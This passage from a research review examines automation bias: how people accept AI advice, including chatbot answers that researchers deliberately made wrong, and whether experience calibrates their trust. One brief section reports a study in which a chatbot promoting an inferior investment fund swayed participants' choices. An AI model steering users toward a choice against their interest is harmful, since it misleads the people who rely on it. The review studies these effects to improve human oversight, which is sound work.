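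The remaining explanation is diffused responsibility, where people feel less need to watch for problems when someone or something else is also watching. In Skitka's experiment, students who said that the aid let them "off-load" responsibility made more errors of omission (a correlation of 0.44) and commission (0.66). But students who had just ignored the gauges might well have described themselves that way afterwards.

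Skitka tested the idea more directly in a second experiment with 144 students, who flew four flights either alone or in pairs. On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not announce, and pairs did no better than individuals. If one person misses about 31% of events, two people watching independently should both miss only about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. Each member of a pair may have left the watching to the other, but Skitka had also given the co-pilots 75 multiplication problems, so they may have been busy with those.

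These explanations predict different changes over long-term use. If excessive trust is the main cause, people should improve as they learn the AI's true record. If the cause is limited attention or a wish to save effort, knowing the record will not help much, and people may check less with each month that passes without a problem. The effect of diffused responsibility would depend more on how an employer divides the work than on how long people have used the AI.

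### Remedies

Explaining the AI's reasoning has helped less than many designers hoped. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which heatmaps on mammograms improved radiologists' accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the radiologists tended to look where the heatmap pointed and to overdiagnose. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 recent works and found that conversational explanations could increase over-reliance while making people more confident. It also found exceptions, including an experiment on assessing disaster damage in which explanations that described causes reduced over-reliance, but only when they pointed to the right part of the image.

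Making people accountable has had mixed results. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful. *Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023) cites a flight simulation in which holding people responsible for their accuracy or overall performance reduced automation bias. According to Romeo and Conti, emphasising responsibility in Kupfer and colleagues' own study of hiring decisions did not significantly change how thoroughly people checked the AI's recommendations, but telling them that the AI might err made them check more.

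Skitka's second experiment also warned some students about omission and commission errors and taught them how to avoid both. These students followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, against 3.84 among students with the ordinary training. But the warning did not reduce omissions, which give a person no instruction to check and no signal that a check is needed. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to each one had a significant effect on either error.

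European law relies partly on awareness. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act names automation bias and requires that the people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to "remain aware" of it. This requirement was originally set to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Romeo and Conti consider the Act's treatment of automation bias inadequate. Skitka's results suggest one reason to agree, since awareness reduced only one of the two errors, and by only about a third.

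In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested three kinds of cognitive forcing, in which participants had to ask for the AI's advice, wait for it, or give their own answer before seeing it. Other participants used the same AI but simply saw its advice with an explanation or a statement of uncertainty. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance when the AI was wrong. But participants preferred the simpler designs and trusted them more, even though they performed worse with them, so a company that chose its design by customer satisfaction would probably choose a less effective one.

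In a 2023 medical study that Romeo and Conti describe, doctors who saw the AI's advice first were more accurate overall but more easily misled when it was wrong. Doctors who answered first sometimes clung to their answers, and when the AI agreed with them, they sometimes came to trust it too much on later cases. This excessive trust is a particular concern over long periods, because a competent doctor and an accurate AI will agree most of the time.

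Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried to direct doctors' attention to the cases that needed it. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating produced by three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the plausible range for the difference was 1.4 to 13.9 points.

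The doctors may have thought harder about the cases with a red light, or they may have accepted the traffic light as uncritically as others accepted ChatGPT. The trial compared the full nudge with no nudge, so we can't tell from its results which of these happened. The researchers had also written the errors themselves, and the other models may have detected them more easily than they would detect a mistake that many language models share.

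In Berger and colleagues' procedure, a person and an AI judge each case without seeing each other's answers, and a second person decides only if they disagree. Across ten datasets, this was more accurate than the usual practice of showing people the AI's advice. *Hybrid Confirmation Trees*, which describes the method's use on images of possible skin cancer, attributes the advantage to uncorrelated errors, because people copy the AI's mistakes when they see its advice but mostly make different ones when they judge independently.

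How much this procedure helps depends on how accurate the people are. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, both people are right 80% of the time, and all three make their mistakes independently. The procedure then gives the right answer 93% of the time and needs the second person in 26% of cases. If the first person instead saw the AI's advice and accepted or rejected it at the average rates in Berger and colleagues' pooled data, she would be right about 84% of the time. If the two people were right 60% of the time, the procedure would be right 79% of the time, and the lender or hospital would do better to let the AI decide. With this AI, the people must be right more than 75% of the time for the procedure to be worth using for accuracy alone.

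The calculation also assumes that the people's mistakes stay independent of the AI's. If they pick up its characteristic errors over years of use, the second person will never see the cases where those errors occur.

### Experience with the task, but not with the AI

Almost none of this research followed the same people for months. The students in Skitka's experiment used their aid for about an hour, and the doctors in the 2025 trial had 75 minutes. Samu and colleagues note that most of the AI interface studies they reviewed also lasted a single session. A colonoscopy study did cover several months, but it measured how well doctors worked without the AI, not whether they accepted its errors.

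The findings about expertise don't show whether people get better at rejecting an AI's errors the longer they use it. The very experienced radiologists had spent years reading mammograms but were new to the AI, so their results show only that knowing the task helps people reject bad advice. To learn whether a radiologist would reject more of the AI's errors after five years of using it than in her first week, researchers would have to test her with wrong advice at both times.

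The closest evidence on long-term reliance comes from changes within single studies. In a 2022 experiment described by Romeo and Conti, people who saw an AI's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while people who saw its weaknesses first underestimated it. Experts adjusted their trust over time, and novices showed more automation bias. This gives some support to the calibration account, at least for people who already know the task. In the 1993 experiment, however, monitoring declined after 20 minutes, which suggests complacency. Neither study lasted long enough to show whether the change would continue, level off or reverse.

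As in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, errors were also far more common than in ordinary work. In the mammogram study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and in both trials with ChatGPT, half the cases contained inserted errors. People might check even less than these participants did if an AI erred only once in 200 cases.

Automation bias is hard to study in the field because wrong advice is rare. For her thesis, Goddard considered monitoring doctors' real prescribing decisions. She would have had to recruit many GP practices to collect enough cases of wrong advice, and she had no ready way to record what the doctors saw on their screens. She therefore tested doctors on 20 invented cases and made the advice wrong in six.

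## How readily do people accept a chatbot's wrong answers?

Researchers can use hidden instructions to make a chatbot give wrong answers as often as they need. Shaw and Nave (2026) did this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which covers three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. They registered their predictions in advance.

Each participant tried seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants worked alone. Others had ChatGPT in a window beside the puzzle, and Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that using it was optional. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one,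 chosen at random, with a short explanation.

### Seven puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

In the first experiment, 359 people attempted puzzles in a laboratory. Those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of them. Those with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, so good advice raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points and bad advice lowered it by about 14.

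Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give anyway. Shaw and Nave did not record participants' first answers, but their other figures allow a rough correction. A wrong answer could mislead only participants who read it, and they read 53% of the wrong answers. The overall 14-point fall in accuracy therefore implies a fall of about 27 points among those who read them. This means that about a third of the wrong answers they accepted (27 in 80) replaced an answer that would have been right.

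Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, found a similar pattern in investing. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of participants who chose that fund by over 20 percentage points, and a chatbot that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

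Shaw and Nave also asked participants how confident they were. In the first experiment, confidence averaged 77.0% with the chatbot and 65.3% without it. Some of this increase was justified, because people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, while people without it solved 46%. But confidence rose about twice as much as accuracy did, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 20 points to about 26.

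People whose chatbot erred more often were also not much less confident. Each additional wrong answer lowered a participant's accuracy over the seven puzzles by about 6 points but their confidence by only about 1 point, and that 1-point drop could have been due to chance. These participants received no feedback, so they could have discovered the errors only by checking the answers themselves.

### Time pressure, money and feedback

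The second experiment limited some of its 485 participants to 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit cut unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, it cut accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. People with the time limit did better with a correct chatbot than people without the limit did alone.

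People with a time limit followed about as many of the chatbot's wrong answers (72%) as people without one (75%). They followed fewer of its right answers (67%, compared with 80%), perhaps because some ran out of time. They therefore followed right and wrong answers at about the same rate, although the change in how well people told the two apart could have been chance.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they read, compared with 20% among the other participants. They also followed 92% of the right answers, compared with 88%, so they had not simply become suspicious of the chatbot.

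Sensitivity (d′), the signal detection measure, rose from about 0.3 to 1.2. Some of this increase probably came from participants solving the puzzles better, since these rates include cases in which they would have given the chatbot's answer anyway. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, because participants received both or neither.

| Share of puzzles solved | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
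|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback raised accuracy in every column, including the one for people working without the chatbot, so motivated participants given a wrong chatbot still scored 19 points below their unaided accuracy, compared with 12 points for the others. This difference may be chance, because each person in this experiment attempted only one puzzle unaided. But there is no sign that motivation reduced the harm a wrong chatbot did relative to having no chatbot.

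### Who resisted?

People who scored higher on a short reasoning test were better at resisting wrong answers, as were people who enjoy effortful thinking ("need for cognition"). People who said they trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and followed more of its wrong answers. But Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so some participants may have reported trusting AI because they had just relied on it.

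*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted chatbots were more accurate than people who did not when a chatbot's first answer to a search question was correct, and less accurate when it was incorrect. Like a change in response bias, this kind of trust makes people accept more answers, whether right or wrong, and doesn't help them pick out the errors.

### Offloading and surrender

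Shaw and Nave define cognitive surrender as accepting an AI's answer without evaluating it. They distinguish this from offloading a single task, as people do with a calculator. In the extreme case of surrender, which they call "autopilot", a person passes the question to the AI without thinking about it.

The researchers distinguished surrender from offloading using the puzzles on which a participant consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They counted following its answer as surrender, and rejecting it and finding the right answer as offloading. Across the three experiments, 73% of these cases were surrender and 20% were offloading. In the other 7%, participants rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. With payment and feedback, surrender fell to 58% and offloading rose to 37%.

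This measure records what people answered, but the definition concerns how they reached the answer. Someone who thinks about the bat and the ball for a minute, decides on 10 cents and then sees the chatbot agree counts as having surrendered. Someone who glances at the chatbot, ignores it and solves the puzzle counts as having offloaded, even though she did the work herself. The 73% is therefore better evidence of how often people gave the chatbot's wrong answer than of how often they stopped thinking.

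### The disappearance of "I don't know"

A person who doubts both her own answer and the AI's can decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still do this when they have a chatbot. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the vehicle a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose details that people rarely describe online because a language model is likely to invent answers about them. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

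In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% among people who could consult it. In a repeat with prerecorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also varied whether accuracy affected participants' pay. Some gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining.

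| Experiment | Money at stake? | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, payment rule stated once | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, payment rule repeated | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
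| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have accepted a wrong answer from the AI in place of a right one they already had or would have reached themselves.

Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence in only one experiment, the one that stated the payment rule once. When no money was at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it. People without the AI were right 28% of the time, so their average confidence nearly matched their accuracy. People with the AI were right 10% of the time, so they were overconfident by about 66 points on average.

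Participants with the AI regained some caution when they could lose money. They consulted it less and got more questions right. In the last two experiments, they also declined to answer about 6 points more often, but still far less often than people without the AI. The researchers had predicted that the risk of losing money would increase "I don't know" answers less when the AI was available, but they found no good evidence of this.

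A right answer wins 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10 cents, so answering makes money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. At the rates in the experiment that repeated this payment rule, people would lose an average of about 3 cents over the six questions without the AI and about 36 cents with it.

When no money was at stake, participants lost nothing by guessing wrong, so it was reasonable to answer every question, even with little idea of the answer. The researchers also counted blank responses and random typing as "I don't know", so some of the participants without the AI may have been bored rather than doubtful, and the AI gave people like them an easy answer to enter. The results with money at stake are better evidence that people lost a useful kind of caution.

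### Can it be sensible to defer?

In both sets of experiments, the researchers made the AI much less reliable than participants had reason to expect. It can be rational to defer to an advisor who is usually better than you, even though that means accepting the advisor's mistakes.

Suppose a person is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and an AI is right on 85%, and their mistakes are independent. Out of every 100 questions, they will both be right on 51 and both be wrong on 6. On 34 questions only the AI will be right, and on 9 only the person will be. When they disagree, the probability that the AI is right is therefore:

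0.34 ÷ (0.34 + 0.09) ≈ 79%

If a person can't tell which of her disagreements with the AI are the ones where it is wrong, she should switch to its answer every time. She will then be right 85% of the time instead of 60%.

Now suppose an experimenter secretly makes the AI wrong on half of the questions. Her rule then gives her the right answer only 50% of the time, and she would do better to ignore the AI. If the AI is wrong on every question, she gets none right, while someone who always ignores the AI still gets 60%. Her rule is sensible, but it looks foolish here because the experimenter changed the AI's reliability without telling her.

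For this reason, Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. They imagine two identical loan applications for which the AI gives the same recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, relying on the AI would be appropriate for the first loan and inappropriate for the second, although no loan officer could have told them apart. They propose asking instead whether the person relied on whichever was more likely to be right, herself or the AI, given what she knew.

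Effort can make it rational to defer even to an AI that is less accurate than you are. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept the AI's answer or work out her own. *When Thinking Pays Off* implies that she should accept the AI's answer whenever

P(human) − P(AI) ≤ λ ÷ (γ + β)

where the two probabilities are the chances that she and the AI are right, λ is the cost of her effort, γ is the gain from a right answer and β is the loss from a wrong one. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, a right answer paid 20 cents and a wrong one cost nothing. If solving a puzzle felt like 5 cents' worth of work, a participant should have deferred to a chatbot up to 25 points less accurate than herself (ignoring the lottery). The participants who received no payment had even less reason to make the effort. This may be why money and feedback made people reject more wrong answers.

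But a person who always defers ignores some of what she knows. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), a philosophy paper, warns that blind deference can hide errors and weaken good habits of thought. It argues for a "total evidence" approach, in which a person weighs the AI's answer alongside her other evidence. In the example above, the person is right 60% of the time on average, but she may be justifiably 95% sure of some answers. If the AI disagrees with one of those, it has only about a 23% chance of being right. She should defer only when her own confidence is below 85%, and this rule works well only if her confidence is calibrated.

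*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. If the person in the example could always tell who was right, she would score 94%, since she and the AI are both wrong on only 6% of the questions. She scores 85% by always deferring, so she loses up to 9 points by not telling good advice from bad. Raees and Papangelis would call her behaviour compliance, while Fok and Weld would call it appropriate unless she had some way to do better.

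### Does this excuse the participants?

Shaw and Nave's participants had a way to do better, because their puzzles were easy to check. If the ball costs 10 cents and the bat costs $1 more, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20, which is too much. Someone who can't find the answer herself can still test the chatbot's answer in a few seconds. Accepting it unchecked makes sense only if she cares more about saving those few seconds than about being right, which may have been true of participants who were not paid for accuracy.

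The film questions are different, because nobody can check what car a character drives without finding the film. The participants also had some reason to trust the AI. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the six questions to three leading chatbots in July 2026, all three failed the question about the car but often answered the others correctly. Someone used to those chatbots could reasonably have expected a better answer than Step 3.5 Flash gave.

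A critic can reply that the case for deferring applies only to choosing between two answers. It does not explain why Shaw and Nave's participants remained so confident as the chatbot's errors accumulated, or why people with an AI almost stopped saying "I don't know". They could have entered the AI's answer as the best available guess and still reported low confidence. When money was at stake, they could have declined to answer.

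This reply is weaker if participants believed the AI was reliable. Someone who thinks it is right 85% of the time should feel fairly sure of its answers, and should give those answers even when a mistake loses as much as a right answer earns. The average confidence of 76 in the film experiment is close to what such a person would report. A mistaken belief about the AI could therefore explain both the confidence and the missing "I don't know" answers.

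Such a belief still needs justification, and a chatbot's general usefulness is weak evidence that it knows the colour of a cartoon turtle. Participants who received feedback also had a chance to correct the belief. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, motivated people solved 64% of the puzzles unaided, and the chatbot was right about half the time. If the people's mistakes were independent of the chatbot's, the chatbot was right in at most 36% of the cases where they disagreed, so these people should usually have kept their own answers. They still followed 58% of the wrong answers they read, though they had only seven puzzles in which to learn how unreliable the chatbot was.

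Together, the experiments are good evidence that people trust an unfamiliar chatbot too much at first. They are weaker evidence that people have stopped thinking, because someone who reasons carefully from a mistaken belief about the AI would often behave the same way.

### What one session can show about long use

Both accounts are compatible with people starting out too trusting, but they differ on whether experience corrects this. Neither set of experiments can settle this, because each person faced only six or seven questions in a single session. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*) also found that reliance on chatbots started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

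Many participants had probably used chatbots for months or years, and their behaviour in the experiments may reflect habits they had already formed. *The Decision to Verify* asked people how familiar they were with chatbots and found that the more familiar users were less accurate when the chatbot's first answer was wrong. This counts slightly against the idea that experience alone teaches people to catch errors. But people who were already less careful may have been more likely to take up chatbots, so the result doesn't show that using them made anyone less careful.

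Ordinary use also differs from these sessions in ways that could make people more or less likely to accept wrong answers over the long term. A chatbot that seldom errs gives its users few mistakes to learn from. But someone who relies on a chatbot at work may remember being embarrassed by one of its errors, a risk that participants in these experiments didn't face. Shaw and Nave leave open whether trust grows or fades with experience, and how people learn to detect wrong answers over time.

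## Do people learn with experience when to trust an AI?

To learn how reliable an AI is, people need evidence about whether its past answers were right. In four experiments, Jones and colleagues gave people an assistant with a good, mixed or bad record, told some of them the correct answers along the way, and then measured how many followed its next piece of advice.

### Five conversations with an assistant

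In the first experiment, 123 undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They got about half of the questions right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, in separate chats that averaged just over a minute. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four chats, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so twice, and an unhelpful one never did. After each chat, students answered the question again and then saw the correct answer.

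In the fifth chat, the assistant always disagreed with the student, whatever its record. If students had learned from the first four chats, more of them should have followed the helpful assistant than the unhelpful one.

The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody saw the correct answers. The third, with 420 students, showed the correct answers to a randomly chosen group and left out the mixed assistant. Its fifth question was a stricter test, because each student had already answered it correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. In the fourth experiment, all 263 participants, who were adults recruited online, saw the correct answers, and some took advice from another participant instead of an AI.

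The table shows how many people gave the adviser's answer after the fifth chat.

| Experiment and adviser | Person's view of the fifth question | Feedback? | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI | Sure, and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI | Sure, and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
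| 4: AI | Sure, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another person | Sure, right or wrong | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

People relied more on assistants with better records when they received feedback, but without feedback the record made no detectable difference. The 10-point gap in favour of the unhelpful assistant in the third experiment could be due to chance.

People also trusted the AI from the start. In the fourth experiment, when the AI disagreed with them in the first chat, they adopted its answer 83% of the time. After a perfect record, this rose to 90% by the last chat, but the increase could be chance. Bad records had a clearer effect. In the first experiment, when the unhelpful assistant disagreed with students, they accepted its answer 56% of the time in the first chat and 35% in the fourth. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly lose trust in these systems rather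 than gain it. But their third experiment suggests that a good record can increase trust, at least when people are sure of their own answer. Students followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time if feedback had confirmed its record, and 38% if it had not.

But every student in that 67% gave up a correct answer. They had learned that the assistant was reliable, which made them more likely to accept its first mistake. So they did well on the track-record test but badly on the wrong-advice test.

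Their decision was still reasonable. Of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong. If an assistant is right 90% of the time and makes its mistakes independently, then the chance that it is right when it disagrees with such an answer is:

(0.45 × 0.9) ÷ (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.1) ≈ 88%

Students with feedback had also just seen the helpful assistant correct two of their own confident mistakes. They had learned that the assistant was better than they previously had evidence for, and that they were worse than they had thought. Both lessons were true in general, but led to the wrong result on the one question the researchers had chosen.

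### What people learn from a record

Half of the students in the third experiment received a one-line hint that stated an answer without arguing for it. Far fewer adopted the answer from a hint (17%) than from a conversation (42%). With feedback, students followed 25% of hints from a helpful source and 6% from an unhelpful one, compared with 19% and 16% without feedback. The source's record had no clearly larger effect on how many students followed a conversation than on how many followed a hint. People may therefore learn to trust a chatbot by noticing how often it has been right, even when it doesn't argue for its answers.

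Human advisers gained almost nothing from a good record, possibly because they explained their answers badly. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. Someone who hears that an adviser was right, but remembers a confused explanation, may give the adviser little credit.

People without feedback did notice some of the AI's errors. When it disagreed with them in the first four chats of the third experiment, they accepted 81% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. In the second experiment, they said that the helpful assistant had been wrong less often than the unhelpful one, but they followed both equally often in the fifth chat. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to reject a particular answer, but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable until someone else confirms it.

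These experiments test whether people can learn from an AI's track record, but five short chats in one sitting can't show what happens over a year. The students also earned nothing for being right. The difference between an assistant that is always right and one that is always wrong is much easier to notice than the differences in accuracy people meet at work. An AI that is right 95% of the time has a 77% chance of making no mistakes in five answers, and one that is right 90% of the time has a 59% chance, so five correct answers are weak evidence of which one someone is using.

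### Feedback outside the laboratory

In ordinary use, feedback is rarely so quick or clear. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know, which makes errors hard to spot. Someone who takes a chatbot's financial or career advice may wait years to see the result. A rejected job application may reflect a chatbot's bad advice, a strong field of candidates or both. On many historical, political and personal questions, people never find out whether the chatbot was right.

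Suppose a loan officer sees 400 recommendations a year from an AI that is right 95% of the time, and she learns the outcome of one in ten. On average she will discover two errors a year, with about a 13% chance of discovering none. If the AI's accuracy slips to 90%, she will discover an average of four a year, too small a difference for her to safely conclude much. To have an 80% chance of detecting this decline by the usual statistical standard, she would need to know the outcomes of about 185 recommendations, which would take more than four and a half years. The lender may well have replaced the AI by then.

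This officer could be an excellent learner and still behave as the compliance account predicts, because she starts out trusting the AI and little happens to change her mind. Jones and colleagues' results therefore support the calibration account's claim that people can learn when to trust an AI, but only where they find out the right answers. Where they don't, the results suggest that people will keep accepting what the AI says, whether or not they should.

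### How trust changes from one answer to the next

When feedback is immediate and plentiful, people can quickly learn when to trust an AI. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people 50 brief animations of coloured dots. After each one, an AI named the most common colour and stated its confidence, and the participant guessed whether the AI was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue. Participants found out after each guess whether they were correct, and the experiment took about nine minutes.

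People with an overconfident AI guessed correctly 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten, so they had learned to discount its confidence. People with an underconfident AI improved from 62% to 88%. Another group had an AI that was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident. They improved from 42% to 69%, but 44% of them never really learned the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

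Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple model. If the AI states confidence c, the person estimates the probability v that it is right:

log[v ÷ (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c ÷ (1 − c)]

Here b is the person's baseline trust, and w is how much weight they give to the AI's confidence. After each round, they compare their estimate with the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjust their baseline trust:

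new b = b + α(g − v)

The learning rate α determines how far b moves, and w changes in a similar way. Participants started with a b of about 0.6 on average, which means they expected an AI that claimed 50% confidence to be right about 65% of the time. If the AI were then wrong and α were 0.2, b would fall to 0.47 and the estimate to about 62%. Without feedback, the person has no g to compare with v, so b does not change. The model therefore fits both of Jones and colleagues' main findings, that trust starts high and that it changes only with feedback.

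People don't always report a change in trust even when they do get feedback. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each completed 30 rounds of grammar, travel-planning and image questions with an AI. After each round, participants learned whether it had been right and estimated its future accuracy. The researchers compared these estimates with a Bayesian benchmark, which treats a person's starting belief p as if it came from S earlier observations:

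updated belief = (S × p + successes) ÷ (S + successes + failures)

If someone starts at 80% and S is 10, one success should raise her belief to 82% and one failure should lower it to 73%. On average, people's estimates moved about half as far as the benchmark. The estimates didn't move at all in 67% of rounds, but when they did, they moved nearly as far as they should have.

Some people's beliefs may have changed slightly even when their estimates didn't, since someone who answers in steps of five can't report a rise from 80% to 82%. People were more likely to change their estimates when the outcome was further from what they expected. An accurate AI mostly succeeds, as users expect, so their trust in it may barely change for weeks and then drop after one failure.

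### Does it matter when the AI errs?

The Bayesian benchmark depends only on the number of successes and failures, so their order shouldn't matter if the AI's accuracy stays the same. But order seems to affect people, although studies disagree on how. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* reports that early errors reduce trust more than later ones, even if the AI is accurate afterwards. A student conference abstract published by the Berlin University Alliance reports that participants trusted the AI more when the error came early rather than late, though the timing had no significant effect on how closely they followed its advice.

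Either reaction could sometimes make sense. If the AI changes over time, a recent error is better evidence of its current accuracy than an old one. An early error may have more lasting effects, because someone who gives up on the AI never sees it do better. In a trivia experiment by PNNL (2025), a US national laboratory, trust fell as soon as a language model made a mistake, then recovered far more slowly than participants' ratings of how reliable the answers were.

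An AI's error can also lead people to rely on it too little. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people who saw the outcomes of a prediction task came to trust an accurate system more over time. But after the AI did worse than they had on a case, they trusted it less on the next one and made larger errors themselves. The AI was better than they were on average, so they should have kept relying on it.

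*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged a system less accurate if it failed on an easy task than if it failed on a hard one. This inference is sensible for a human colleague but may mislead people about a chatbot, which can fail at tasks they find easy and still do well at tasks they find hard.

A language model could reduce the need for feedback by showing users how likely each answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compared three models' confidence in their own answers with people's confidence in those answers after reading an explanation. The models' confidence was generally better calibrated than people's and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers chose explanations whose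 wording matched the model's confidence, though users' confidence generally remained less well calibrated than the model's. The model therefore already contains some of the information users need, but an ordinary answer doesn't convey it.

### Different users and longer use

People who get the same help may use it differently. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, gave 132 adults an hour of puzzles that involved putting six objects in order. For 20 minutes, some could accept a small penalty to have an AI reveal one or three positions. When the AI revealed three, people who had done well at the start asked for help later and more selectively, while weaker solvers asked earlier and more often.

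In a final round without the AI, heavy users placed an average of 4.2 objects correctly, compared with 5.0 among people of similar starting ability who had never asked for help. Light users did about as well as similar non-users. But participants chose how much help to request, so the heavy users may have been the people who found the puzzles hardest to learn. The AI was also never wrong, so the experiment can't show whether light users would have been better at catching its errors.

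Jones and colleagues likewise found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade. People who said they knew more about a subject were no harder to persuade about it than anyone else.

Some evidence suggests that whether trust rises or falls depends on how long people use the AI. During the writing sessions in *Authorship Drift* (2026), trust in a language model rose by 0.11 points on a seven-point scale with each exchange. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students who used GitHub Copilot, which suggests code. After their first use, 49% trusted it more and 17% trusted it less. After extended use, 39% reported that their trust had risen further and 37% that it had fallen.

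The calibration account would predict roughly this if the students discovered Copilot's faults as they worked. Code gives better feedback than most advice, because a program that crashes is plainly wrong. But a change in overall trust doesn't show whether students became better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. The same is true of a field study described in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI more over time even though they recognised its imperfections. They may have learned that its faults were minor, or just got used to them.

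In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German campus three times over six months. The share who used AI every day rose from 52% to 96%. On the hardest of four test problems, 48% answered correctly in the final survey, and participants' average confidence in their solution was about 35 percentage points higher than their accuracy.

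The study lasted six months, much longer than most of the experiments, but it provides little evidence about how individuals changed. It had 21 respondents in the first survey, 36 in the second and 23 in the third, as some people dropped out and others joined. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to stay. The study had no comparison group and no tests of statistical significance. The overconfidence result comes from a single hard problem, so it isn't evidence that six months of AI use made anyone more overconfident.

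### Using AI more than expected

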